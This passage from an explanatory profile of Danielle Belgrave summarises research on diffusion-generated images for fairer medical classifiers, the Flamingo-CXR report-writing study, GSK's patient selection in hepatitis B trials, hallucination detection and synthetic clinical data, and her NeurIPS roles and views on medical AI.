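Models that read medical images often do worse at a new hospital, where the equipment or patients differ from those in the training data, a difference called distribution shift. They may also do worse for groups who rarely appear in the training data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tackled both problems by generating extra images in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*.

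They used a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. The method has three steps:

1. Train the diffusion model on images with a known diagnosis, adding undiagnosed images where available. The researchers also told the model the diagnosis and, in some versions, the hospital or the patient's sex, age or skin tone, so that they could later request, for instance, a melanoma on a man's skin.
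2. Generate new images with equal numbers from each group, keeping each disease as common as it was in the original data.
3. Train a separate diagnostic model on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

Suppose the original data contain 900 images of women and 100 of men, and 5% of the images show melanoma. A set of 1,000 synthetic images would contain about 500 of each sex, with about 25 melanomas in each half. The diagnostic model then learns by minimising

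α · (average error on real images) + (1 − α) · (average error on synthetic images)

where α is the share of real images. The team chose α by testing different mixtures. Half of the training images were real for tissue samples and a quarter for skin. For chest X-rays the best balance of accuracy and fairness came from using no real images at all at this stage, although the diffusion model had learned from real ones.

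Ktena and colleagues measured fairness as the gap between the model's scores for the best-served and worst-served groups. This gap can shrink because the model gets worse for the best-served group, so they also reported overall performance.

The first test was to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using tissue images from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. On images from a hospital absent from the training data, the best version was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than a model trained without extra images. But it was only 3.2% better than a model trained on real images with randomly altered colours, a common technique that takes little computation. The second comparison is more informative, because altering colours is an obvious remedy for differences in staining. In the preprint, the improvement over the simplest model was 7.7 percentage points.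 That figure and the 48.5% cannot describe the same comparison, since 7.7 points would be a 48.5% gain only if the simplest model had been right 16% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%.

For chest X-rays, the team trained on 201,055 images from one American collection and tested on 17,723 from another. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with a disease above one without it. Average AUC over five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women fell by 44.6%, from about 0.07 to 0.04. The benefit was large for an enlarged heart but marginal for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The racial gap fell by 31.7%, but the team could measure this only on the collection used for training, because the other had no data on race.

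The gains were largest for skin disease, where the team trained on labelled cases from Hawaii and California and ran the hardest test on images from Australia. Sensitivity to skin cancers, the share of cases the model detected, rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. In this experiment, the researchers had deliberately limited the under-represented sex to at most 100 training images. That sex was also over-represented in the Australian test set, which gave any improvement for it more weight in the results. The diffusion model had already been trained on Australian images without their diagnoses, so the setting was not entirely new to it. With up to 1,000 images from the under-represented sex, the benefits were smaller, and the team noted a minor decline in performance in some cases.

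Dermatologists also examined the synthetic skin images and considered only half of them good enough to diagnose. For those images, their first diagnosis matched the intended disease 56% of the time, about the same as for real images (54%). Ktena and colleagues warned that a diffusion model can reproduce the biases of its training data or generate wrong images for rare groups, and that synthetic images should not replace efforts to collect more varied real ones.

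Later studies have supported that caution. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) tested methods that stop a model from using signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The methods reduced unfairness on familiar data, but the improvement did not carry over to new settings. Ktena's team had measured gains directly on new data, which makes their result more encouraging, but a hospital elsewhere would still need to check the model on its own patients. In 2026, *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* extended the use of diffusion models to health records, and *AI alignment in medical imaging* used them to test image classifiers for hidden bias. The second paper describes diffusion models as still hard to train.

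### Radiology reports written by a model

In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could write a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray. They built Flamingo-CXR by further training Flamingo, a DeepMind model that handles both images and text, on X-rays and reports from intensive care in the United States and hospital wards in India. On a standard automatic score for clinical content, Flamingo-CXR scored 0.519, just above the best earlier system's 0.514.

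The more important part of the study compared the model's reports with human ones. Sixteen radiologists in India assessed 554 cases without knowing which reports came from the model. In one task, they saw an X-ray with two reports and chose the more useful one or declared a tie. They rated the model's report at least as good as the original in 43% of American cases and 60% of Indian ones. Two radiologists judged each case, and at least one of them rated the model's report equal or better in more than 60% of cases in both countries. That higher figure includes ties and cases where the second radiologist preferred the human report. For abnormal American X-rays, both radiologists preferred the human report 38% of the time.

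In another task, the radiologists corrected one report at a time. They marked an error as clinically significant if it could harm the patient or affect treatment.

| X-rays | Errors per model report (significant) | Errors per human report (significant) |
|---|---:|---:|
| India, normal | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.08) |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| United States, abnormal | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.10) |

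The model made fewer errors than radiologists on the Indian X-rays but about three times as many on abnormal American ones, whose original reports were more detailed and less standardised. It sometimes missed mild abnormalities, put findings in the wrong place or miscounted pacemaker leads.

The radiologists' measured error rates are probably too high, because they could consult earlier scans and the patient's history, while the assessors saw only one frontal X-ray. If a report compared that image with an earlier one, an assessor could mark the comparison as an error without being able to check it. The model also worked from a single image, at reduced resolution, so the study did not compare it with radiologists under normal working conditions for either.

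The model and the radiologists often made errors on different cases, which suggested they might do better together. Tanno and colleagues tested this by applying the assessors' corrections to the model's reports. Among the Indian reports that needed editing, the share that at least one radiologist rated equal to or better than the original rose from 63% to 80%. For the American reports it rose from 54% to 66%. The team did not measure whether correcting a draft takes less time than writing a report, which matters if the aim is to relieve a shortage of radiologists.

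Both DeepMind papers report tests on stored images. No doctor acted on the models' answers, so the results do not show whether patients would have received better or faster treatment. A busy radiologist might also accept a fluent but mistaken draft that a study assessor, whose job was to look for errors, would correct.

Flamingo-CXR was among the leading systems of 2023, but newer models do more. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, describes systems that classify X-rays, locate abnormalities, write reports and answer questions about them. Research on shared reporting has also continued, including *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* by Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, cites the Flamingo-CXR evaluation as evidence that such models show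 promise but make clinically significant errors. It concludes that, for now, they are better suited to assisting doctors than to interpreting images on their own.

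## GSK, NeurIPS and her public statements on AI in medicine

Belgrave returned to GSK as a vice president in GSK.ai, the company's artificial intelligence and machine learning group. She probably returned in late 2023 or early 2024, judging by the affiliations on her DeepMind papers. The latest dated evidence of her post is from June 2026, when the London Tech Week conference billed her as GSK's "VP of AI/ML".

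Kim Branson, who came from the biotechnology company Genentech in 2019, heads GSK.ai. The group had nearly 100 researchers and engineers around 2021, according to Stony Brook University's *Kim Branson, PhD*. Belgrave leads its clinical development team, which works on the stage when drugs are tested in people.

She described the job to Ben Lorica in *Danielle Belgrave on Generative AI in Pharma and Medicine*, an interview that appeared on 30 May 2025 on the *Radar podcast* from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Her team studies how patients differ in order to improve recruitment for clinical trials and match patients with treatments. She had asked the same question about asthma, but a drug company can act on the answer by changing whom it enrols. O'Reilly released first-person notes instead of a transcript, so the wording may not be exactly hers.

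### Choosing patients for a trial

A drug that helps only some patients looks weaker when a trial includes everyone, so the trial has to be larger to detect the effect. For a trial with two equal arms, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the recovery rates with and without the drug. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 1% of patients recover without the drug and 10% with it. The trial needs about 130 patients per arm. If researchers can pick out patients of whom 20% will recover with the drug, about 50 per arm are enough. The drawback is that the trial then provides no evidence about the patients it left out.

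GSK selected patients in this way for its trials of bepirovirsen, a drug for chronic hepatitis B. Standard antiviral drugs suppress the virus, but patients usually take them for life. Only about 1% a year reach a functional cure, in which the virus and its surface antigen, a viral protein, remain undetectable in the blood after treatment stops. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, earlier trial data suggested that patients with less surface antigen were most likely to respond. GSK therefore limited its two final-stage trials to people with levels between 100 and 3,000 international units per millilitre. It randomly assigned 1,838 adults to weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks, and about 20% of those who received the drug reached a functional cure, according to CIDRAP's *Phase 3 trials of novel drug show functional cure*.

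That selection rule uses only one blood measurement. Four in five treated patients still did not reach a functional cure, and a machine learning model that combined many measurements might predict which ones would. GSK says in *We've seen an explosion in computing power* that its researchers can predict responses to a potential hepatitis B therapy, almost certainly this one. Belgrave told O'Reilly that GSK had published work on differences in response to its hepatitis B drug. Neither source gives the accuracy of the predictions.

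Accuracy matters because a model's mistakes would leave some patients without a cure. Suppose 20 of 100 eligible patients would respond to a drug, and a model recommends treating 50 people, including 16 of those 20. The response rate among treated patients would be 32%, compared with 20% if all 100 were treated, but four people would miss a cure. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug's side effects, its price and the alternatives.

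*Immunomodulation by bepirovirsen may induce killing of infected hepatocytes*, a study of blood samples from 82 people who took bepirovirsen, found that proteins linked to the liver and to cell death had risen by week eight, especially in responders. Such a signal may help explain how the drug works or help decide whether to continue treatment, but it comes too late to decide whom to enrol.

A model trained on these trials would also have gaps in its data, because the trials included relatively few Black and Hispanic or Latino patients. AJMC reported that this limits how far the results apply to those groups. Belgrave's DeepMind colleagues had encountered the same problem in medical images.

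### Predicting who benefits

Branson told McKinsey's *GSK’s Kim Branson on driving innovation with AI and machine learning* that GSK was working on models to predict the effect of a treatment on an individual. This is harder than predicting who will recover. For patients with characteristics x, the average effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

where Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the drug, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E means the average. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so researchers have to estimate the effect by comparing similar patients in the two arms of a randomised trial.

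In chronic hepatitis B, predicting who will be functionally cured after taking the new drug is nearly the same as predicting who will be cured because of it, since functional cures are rare without the drug. In depression, many people improve without treatment, so a model could predict recovery accurately and still be useless for choosing a treatment if it had only identified the people who would have recovered anyway. Randomised drug trials have the comparison group that Belgrave's online therapy records lacked, though trials are usually too small to estimate effects precisely in many subgroups.

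Another of GSK's examples is lupus, an autoimmune disease that can damage organs. The company says its algorithms use genetic and genomic data to identify the patients least likely to respond to traditional treatments, so that they can avoid the side effects and look for alternatives. GSK's article gives no error rates for this model either.

### Linking genes to tissue images

Belgrave told O'Reilly that it was hard to single out the most useful application of AI at GSK, but she highlighted combining genome sequences and molecular measurements with computational pathology, the computer analysis of tissue images. Genetic data may reveal that two patients' tumours have different mutations, while an image shows how the cells are arranged and what surrounds them. If a model can learn which visible patterns go with which genetic differences, researchers may be able to define subgroups of patients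 biologically and understand why a drug works in one of them. This is similar to the search for endotypes in asthma, but with richer data on each patient.

An association between a mutation and a pattern in an image doesn't establish that either affects the response to a drug, so researchers need experiments to test this. GSK describes a "lab-in-the-loop", in which a model proposes experiments, scientists carry them out, and the results help to choose the next ones. The method behind it, active learning, selects the observations that should be most informative when only a limited number can be made. Belgrave had worked on a related idea at DeepMind, where she wanted to reduce the amount of data doctors need to collect from each patient.

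GSK and King's College London are running a lung cancer trial. According to GSK, the researchers are growing organoids (small pieces of living tissue) from the tumours of 200 patients who have had surgery, and combining them with AI and imaging. The cancer returns within a few years in about half of the patients with advanced but operable tumours. GSK's account does not connect Belgrave with this trial.

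### Detecting false answers from language models

Since returning to GSK, Belgrave has also co-written research on general methods. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to catch hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes give. Of the six authors, Belgrave is at GSK and the other five are at Oxford.

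The method relies on the tendency of a model to give varying answers when it is unsure:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and turn each answer into a point in space, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
2. Find a few extreme points, called archetypes, so that a mixture of them can approximate every answer.
3. Calculate the volume of the shape that has the archetypes as its corners. A large volume means that the answers disagree, and above a chosen threshold the system warns the user.
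4. If a replacement is needed, choose the least unusual answer.

The team justified the third step with a theorem. If V is the volume of a shape that contains all the answers, then their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, is at most log V. A small volume therefore guarantees that the answers are concentrated, but not that they are true.

For the fourth step, the team ranked each answer in three ways: how far it is from its nearest neighbours, how far it is from the average answer, and how much it depends on archetypes that other answers rarely use. Each ranking gives a number

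p = (1 + number of answers at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of answers and the count includes the answer itself. The overall suspicion score is −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃). With nine answers, one that is the most extreme in all three rankings has p = 0.2 each time and scores about 9.7. One that is the least extreme in all three scores 0, and the system would choose it.

Phillips and colleagues tried the method on five sets of questions with four language models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8b and Llama 3.1-8b. They measured detection by the probability that the method assigns more uncertainty to a wrong answer than to a right one. On the two medical sets this ranged from 61% to 73%, where guessing would give 50%. By this measure the method beat all three rivals in only four of the eight combinations of model and medical dataset, though they called their medical results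 superior. With Llama on one of the medical sets, the method scored 67%, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 76%.

The results for correction were more consistent. Replacing the model's default answer with the least suspicious one reduced the rate of false answers by 5 to 9 percentage points on one medical set and by 15 to 31 points on the other. But the team included only questions that the model had answered both rightly and wrongly. When a model always gets a question wrong, there is no correct answer to choose, so the benefit over all questions would be smaller. This is why the method failed with Qwen on a set of trivia questions, where the model was often "confidently wrong" and the error rate rose by half a point.

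### Synthetic records in place of real ones

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing patient records. *Improving Clinical Dataset Condensation with Mode Connectivity-based Trajectory Surrogates* (Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by building small synthetic datasets to train models in place of the real ones. Belgrave is again the only author from GSK.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, step by step, from a random starting point to a state in which it makes few errors. Earlier methods recorded this path on real data and then adjusted the synthetic records until a model trained on them followed a similar one. The recorded path is erratic, and storing it can take hundreds of snapshots. The team replaced it with a smooth curve:

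Φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)φ + t²θ_T

Here θ₀ and θ_T are the model's parameters at the start and end, and φ is a control point that bends the curve to keep errors low. The curve runs from θ₀ to θ_T as t goes from 0 to 1, and the computer needs to store only these three sets of parameters. Nganjimi and colleagues reported better results than earlier condensation methods across five clinical datasets, and performance comparable to training on real data.

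Synthetic records are not automatically private. Each one summarises many patients, which weakens its link to any one of them, but a formal guarantee requires differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single person's data can affect the result. Csauthors.net, a database of computer science papers, lists Belgrave as a co-author of the "Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge", a NeurIPS 2020 competition that set methods for generating synthetic data against methods for re-identifying patients.

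### NeurIPS and Women in Machine Learning

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the leading annual meetings in machine learning. Belgrave has held four kinds of office there:

- 2022: program chair, with Alekh Agarwal, Kyunghyun Cho and Alice Oh
- 2024: senior program chair, working with four program chairs
- 2025: general chair, with Cheng Zhang of Meta
- 2025 and 2026: member of the board of the foundation that runs the conference

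NeurIPS's *Organizers* and *Organizing Committee* for 2024 list the first two offices. Program chairs run the reviewing of papers and decide which to accept. They also set the rules for doubtful cases. In 2021, the chairs sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent sets of reviewers to find out how arbitrary the decisions were. They told authors that a recommendation to accept from either set would be enough unless the other found a fatal flaw, according to an email reproduced in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). If each set would accept 25 of 100 papers but they agreed on only 13, the conference would accept up to 37 under this rule. The chairs accepted some extra papers to avoid penalising authors for taking part in an experiment.

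Belgrave co-wrote *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which used a randomised trial and other experiments at NeurIPS 2022 to study how people judge the quality of reviews.

General chairs oversee the whole conference. NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* lists 60 people in 21 roles for the 2025 meeting in San Diego and Mexico City, including chairs for workshops, tutorials, ethics review and experiments on the conference itself. Zhang, who shared the role of general chair, had been one of the program chairs under Belgrave in 2024.

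The foundation's board has three officers and twelve other members, according to NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2025* and its 2026 counterpart. Belgrave is the only member from a drug company in either year. Most of the others work at universities or technology companies.

She has also worked with Women in Machine Learning, which has held an annual workshop since 2006. She was its senior program chair in 2017 and gave an invited talk at its twentieth-anniversary workshop in San Diego in 2025. She has also been featured at two regional meetings, Khipu (while she was at Microsoft) and the Five Islands AI Conference (in 2024).

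### Her views on medical AI

Belgrave's interview and talks concern medicine. She does not discuss AI risk or regulation outside it, and her views on those subjects cannot be inferred from her views on medical AI.

Belgrave's main concern is scarce data. GSK's article quotes her on an "explosion" in the scale of data, but this growth is mostly in the number of measurements. She told O'Reilly that researchers now collect large amounts of data on small numbers of patients. Her one wish would be for reliable ways to represent patients when datasets are small.

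If researchers measure 20,000 genes in 100 patients and test each gene for a link with response to a drug, about 1,000 genes will appear to be linked at the 5% significance level even if none is. One remedy is a foundation model, which learns general patterns from a large collection of data before researchers adapt it to a small one. Belgrave pointed to such models for tissue images and single cells. However, a foundation model can only transfer what it learned from other patients, who may not resemble those with a rare subtype. Synthetic data has the same limit. For a rare disease, recruiting more patients may help more than new methods.

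Belgrave argued that medicine needs strong safeguards against hallucinations because the stakes are as high as the rewards. GSK has had a responsible AI team since 2019. The team has written principles for the company's use of AI and uses model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and where it may fail. One group measures accuracy and hallucinations in Jules, GSK's internal language model. Jules can coordinate several AI agents, each built for one kind of data, such as genetics or laboratory experiments, and combine their answers. This makes errors harder to trace, because one agent's mistake can become a premise for the next.

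Another difficulty is that a model can be "confidently wrong", a problem Belgrave studied with Phillips and colleagues. A company can catch such errors by checking answers against known facts, but the most valuable questions in drug research often have no known answer. Belgrave gave no hallucination rate for Jules, so outsiders cannot judge from the interview how well GSK's safeguards work.

Lorica asked Belgrave about protecting privacy with federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their records, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. She said that neither was necessarily part of her daily work. Her team often uses a trusted research environment instead, which is a secure system where outside researchers can analyse data without taking it away. This is simpler, but it is awkward for research on rare subtypes, which needs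 to combine patient data from several institutions. She did, however, co-write a 2025 paper on federated learning for clinical data.

Belgrave was optimistic about personalised medicine, citing more data, faster computers and better knowledge of biology. In her talk for Women in Machine Learning, *Understanding the patient journey*, she described the goal as moving from "machine intelligence" to "health intelligence". By "health intelligence" she meant AI that accounts for how patients differ and how their illnesses develop, to support "more precise and compassionate patient care". As in her 2017 paper on asthma, she wanted to combine searching for patterns in data with testing hypotheses.

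The strongest objection to this programme is that describing differences between patients does not alone improve their treatment. A model may divide patients into subtypes that all do best on the same drug, so knowing the subtype would not help a doctor treat them. Success requires a measurement that doctors can take before treatment and evidence that it predicts benefit, as the hepatitis B example shows. Even for hepatitis B, AJMC reported that many more clinics will have to start measuring the amount of surface antigen before they can identify the patients eligible for the drug.
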